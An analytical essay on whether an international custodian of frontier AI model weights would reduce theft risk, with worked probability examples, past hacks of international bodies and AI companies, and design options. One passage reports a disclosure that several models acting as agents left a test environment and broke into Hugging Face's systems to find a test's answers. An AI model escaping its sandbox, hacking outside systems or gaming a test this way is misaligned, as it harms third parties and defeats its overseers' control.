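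Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and it can't tell which effect is larger. It expects centralisation to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have an especially strong motive. If the same is true of international custody, a custodian would be most useful against criminals and smaller states, and least useful against a powerful state that had refused to join.

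### A worked example

Suppose three companies each have one leading model and a 5% chance of having it stolen in any year. A custodian holding all three models has a 2% chance of a break-in, in which all three would be stolen. These figures are assumptions, and the thefts are also assumed to be independent.

Suppose three companies each have a 5% chance of theft in a year, a custodian would have a 2% chance, and the thefts are independent. Without the custodian, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the custodian replaces the companies as the only holder, the chance falls to 2%. If the companies keep their copies, it rises to 1 − (0.95³ × 0.98), or about 16%. An escrow vault, which stores copies while the companies keep theirs, can't by itself reduce the chance of theft, however good its security, because the companies remain as easy to rob as before.

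The custodian's advantage is smaller when measured by the average number of models stolen. The three companies together lose an average of 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, models a year, while a custodian that replaces them loses 3 × 0.02, or 0.06. The custodian has to keep its own annual risk below 5% to reduce the average number of models stolen, but only below about 14% to reduce the chance that at least one is stolen.

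The right threshold depends on how similar the models are. If all three can help someone break into the same computer systems, a thief who has one gains little from the others, and the right threshold is closer to 14%. If each has different abilities, 5% is more appropriate. In an intermediate case where each additional stolen model adds a quarter as much harm as the first, the custodian does better than the companies if its risk is below about 9.6%.

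Concentration also makes the worst outcome, the theft of all three models in the same year, much more likely. The chance is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, if separate companies hold the models and one in 50 if the custodian holds them.

### How thieves might respond

The 2% figure ignores the likelihood that thieves will try harder when the prize is bigger. Suppose that three foreign spy teams used to target one company each. Once the custodian is the only holder, all three can turn to it without any increase in their budgets. If each has an independent 2% chance of success, the custodian's yearly risk is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. A larger prize might attract still more teams:

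| Who holds the models | Teams attacking the custodian | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Average number of models stolen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | None | 14.3% | 0.15 |
| Custodian only | One | 2.0% | 0.06 |
| Custodian only | Three | 5.9% | 0.18 |
| Custodian only | Eight | 14.9% | 0.45 |
| Custodian and companies | One | 16.0% | 0.21 |
| Custodian and companies | Three | 19.3% | 0.32 |

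With three teams, a theft is still less likely than it was with separate companies, but thieves steal more models on average. The custodian becomes worse on both measures only with eight teams. A custodian can therefore make a theft less likely even if thieves try a good deal harder, but much less extra effort is enough to stop it from reducing the number of models stolen.

The teams' chances of success probably wouldn't be independent. A defence that stops one team will often stop the others, which would make the risk from three teams lower than 5.9%. But teams working for the same government could learn from each other's failures.

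Defenders can also respond, by pooling the companies' security budgets. If that halved each team's chance of success to 1%, the risk from three teams would be about 3%, below both thresholds. But pooling requires the companies to stop guarding copies of their own, so it would not help an escrow vault.

### Attacks on international organisations

States do spy on neutral international bodies. In April 2018 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, targeted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, four GRU officers travelled there on diplomatic passports and parked a rental car next to the headquarters with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot. They planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that was analysing chemical agents for the OPCW. These are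 allegations in an indictment and have not been tested in court.

Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April with British help, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The OPCW (2018) thanked the Netherlands, which, as host country, is responsible for protecting its headquarters. A weights custodian would also need its host's intelligence service to catch spies outside its premises, even though some members might fear that service.

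The indictment also describes successful thefts from international sports bodies. When hacking from Russia failed, GRU teams allegedly travelled to places where anti-doping officials were staying and broke into their accounts through hotel Wi-Fi. Hackers then published private or medical information about roughly 250 athletes. A custodian could defend against this by ensuring no laptop or password outside the building gives access to the weights.

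Carelessness made a 2019 attack on the United Nations easier. TechSpot's *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year* reports that hackers got in through a known flaw in Microsoft software, which the UN hadn't patched even though Microsoft had offered a fix months earlier. Cybersecurity Help's *Leaked docs show dozens of United Nations servers hacked* counts at least 40 compromised servers and cites a senior UN official's estimate that the hackers downloaded about 400 gigabytes.

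That is about a quarter of the size of the published Kimi K3 file. A vault with strict limits on outgoing data should be able to stop a transfer that large, but the same transfer may go undetected on an ordinary office network.

The UN said much less about the attack until reporters obtained an internal document. In the *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, the UN spokesman called the attack well resourced but "not a landmark event". The UN Human Rights Office's *Clarification of circumstances surrounding hacking of OHCHR* (2020) acknowledged that hackers had reached a directory of user names but denied that they had obtained passwords or sensitive data from that office. The two accounts may cover different servers, so they don't necessarily contradict the 400-gigabyte estimate.

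A cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which it announced in January 2022, is closer to the danger that critics of a vault have in mind. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had put records about missing people, detainees and separated families on the same servers. Hackers broke into those servers and reached the data of more than 515,000 people without having to attack each society separately. They used a flaw that the organisation had not yet fixed and remained undetected for about 70 days. The organisation said it had to presume that the hackers had copied the data.

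The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, has had at least two serious intrusions. The ICC (2023) concluded that an attack in September 2023 was attempted espionage but could not confirm who was responsible. The court holds information about protected witnesses. It is unclear whether the attackers copied any data, according to *ICC data breach (2023)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The ICC (2025) reported that it had contained another "sophisticated and targeted" incident in June 2025. The court did not disclose whether the attackers had reached sensitive information, according to The Record's *International Criminal Court targeted by new ‘sophisticated’ attack*.

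The ICC has to guard against infiltration as well as hacking. The court also said in 2023 that a hostile intelligence officer had almost succeeded in joining it as an intern. *ICC says cyberattack was espionage attempt* identifies him as a Russian spy who posed as a Brazilian in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that an international body's neutral status won't protect it from hackers. They are weaker evidence about how secure a vault would be, because all of these organisations ran ordinary networks with email, websites and remote staff. An offline vault would avoid many of the weaknesses that let the hackers in, but a data centre handling members' queries would have to keep some of them.

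Even so, a specialist agency can fail. In 2016 a CIA programmer stole a collection of the agency's hacking tools. The agency discovered the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the tools. Its investigators estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They admitted that the agency might not have known about the theft if he had secretly given the tools to a foreign state. A custodian of model weights that had never reported a theft might likewise have failed to notice one.

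### Known thefts from AI companies

Publicly known security failures at AI companies include leaked weights, stolen technical documents and at least one break-in by AI agents. RAND's examples of leaked weights, from Meta and Mistral, both began with outsiders who had legitimate access. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and someone put it on a file-sharing network in 2023. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer for a leak in 2024. A custodian that licensed copies to members would create the same kind of risk.

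Employees have also taken secrets other than weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work. A two-person rule would make this harder.

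Companies don't always tell the public about a breach. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, because it did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

Monroy (2026), in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that in July 2026 several of its models, acting as AI agents, left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which stores and distributes models for many developers, to look for the answers to a test. The attack came from an American company that had not meant to attack anyone, whereas security planners tend to think about hostile states. Two days after the disclosure, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented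 cyber incident'?*, reported that there were calls for more transparency and that the FBI had declined to comment.

Much of what the press calls theft from AI companies is distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. Examples include the cases reported in IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026) and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Placing the weights in custody would not prevent distillation while the companies continued to sell access to their models.

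None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a government stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a careful spy would leave no sign and a victim might keep quiet to protect its share price. International organisations can be as secretive as companies. TechSpot points out that the UN had no legal duty to report its breach to a regulator or the public.

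The two records can't show whether companies or international bodies are easier to steal from, because nobody knows how many attacks failed, how many thefts remain secret, or how hard the thieves tried. The 5% and 2% in the worked example could each be several times too high or too low.

### Theft by members and by the host

Member states may be better placed than excluded states to steal the weights, because they appoint some of the guards an excluded state would have to get past. A member's staff may also know the building's layout, maintain its machines, and have a right to be there. Spies get jobs at AI companies too, but they have to deceive the company to be hired.

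Suppose each of nine members independently has a 1% chance per year of copying the weights through its own staff. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%, more than four times the 2% risk from outsiders. The chance of theft from either source is 10.5%. A theft would still be less likely than with the three companies, but the custodian would lose more than twice as many models on average. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how even a small risk from each member can outweigh the benefit of stronger security against outsiders.

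Members would probably differ a great deal in how much they would gain from stealing a model. A government with no frontier developers would gain the most, if it had the chips to run the model. A government that already had equally good models would have less use for the weights but might want to look for weaknesses in a rival's model. Some members might also have poor security, so an excluded state could recruit one of their officials without approaching the site.

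Theft by a member would also be awkward to investigate, because the suspected state would have a vote on the response and access to confidential discussions of the evidence. Members would need to agree in advance that a suspected state loses access to the investigation, though rivals might then make false accusations to get each other excluded.

Split keys protect the weights from a dishonest member only while they are in storage. Once the model is running, the member hosting it has the best opportunity to copy the weights.

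Concentrating models in one place is most dangerous when rivals deposit them together, because the host country could then take models it couldn't easily get otherwise. The United States can already put pressure on American companies within its borders, so keeping only their models in an American vault would add little to its power. Adding secret Chinese models would give it more reason to seize the contents, and China would face the same temptation if the vault were on its territory.

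### Whether shared ownership deters an attack

Shared ownership might make theft less tempting, because an attack on a jointly owned vault is an attack on every member, and several governments can impose a heavier penalty than one company can. MacAskill also wants non-members to benefit from his project, partly to give them less reason to steal its weights. Under his draft treaty for Forethought, a country that launches cyberattacks on members would lose those benefits, including AI-related trade.

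These penalties would affect some governments more than others. A government that stole the weights would no longer need to buy access to that model. It would still lose access to later models, so the threat of cutting it off works best if the project keeps producing better ones. A custodian that only stored old models would have nothing comparable to withhold. A country already under heavy sanctions would also have little trade left to lose.

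Penalties also require members to agree on who was responsible. The UN's spokesman said assigning blame for the 2019 attack was "very fuzzy and uncertain", and the ICC could not confirm who attacked it in 2023. If the evidence came from one member's intelligence service, other members might doubt it or be unwilling to damage their relations with the suspect.

The OPCW case is evidence against shared ownership as a deterrent. Russia was one of the organisation's 193 member states in 2018. If the American allegations are true, the GRU tried to break into an organisation that the Russian government helped to run and finance. Membership may have encouraged the attack, since the OPCW was in a position to embarrass Russia.

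States might be less likely to attack a custodian that also held their own models, because a successful attack would show others how to steal those too. But this restraint would be weakest in a crisis, when a state might care more about getting a rival's model than about protecting its own.

### Designs that make the danger better or worse

The risk of theft is a decisive objection to a vault that keeps usable copies of current models while the developers keep using their own. Such a vault adds a target that holds all the models in one place, without making the existing targets safer. If the only purpose is to help investigators check a model after an accident, a hash is often enough and avoids this risk.

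Encrypting the copies and dividing the key remove most of the danger from escrow. Even if a thief had a 1% chance each year of exploiting a flaw common to every state's key device and also getting the encrypted file, the chance of at least one theft would rise only from 14.3% to 15.1%. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for reliable evidence, as long as the custodian rarely decrypts anything.

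Keeping the weights in one place is easiest to justify when the custodian holds the only copies and nobody is running the model. The site can be small and offline, and no company has a copy to steal, provided that inspectors have found them all. The members can keep their key shares at home, so that neither the host nor any other single member can open the vault.

A shared data centre is the hardest form of custody to defend because it has to decrypt the weights to run them. It can still be safer than leaving the models with companies, but only if it replaces the companies' copies and the combined risk of theft by outsiders, members and the host is low. If it holds several developers' models, that risk probably has to be close to the 5% threshold, unless the models are so similar that stealing one is almost as useful as stealing them all.

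A custodian could make itself a less attractive target by giving each model its own building, guards and encryption key. A thief who wanted three models would then again need three successful break-ins. The members would lose some of the savings from a shared defence, and they would have to avoid using the same equipment at every site. They might do this only for the newest deposits, since thieves have little reason to steal a model once open-weight models have caught up with it.
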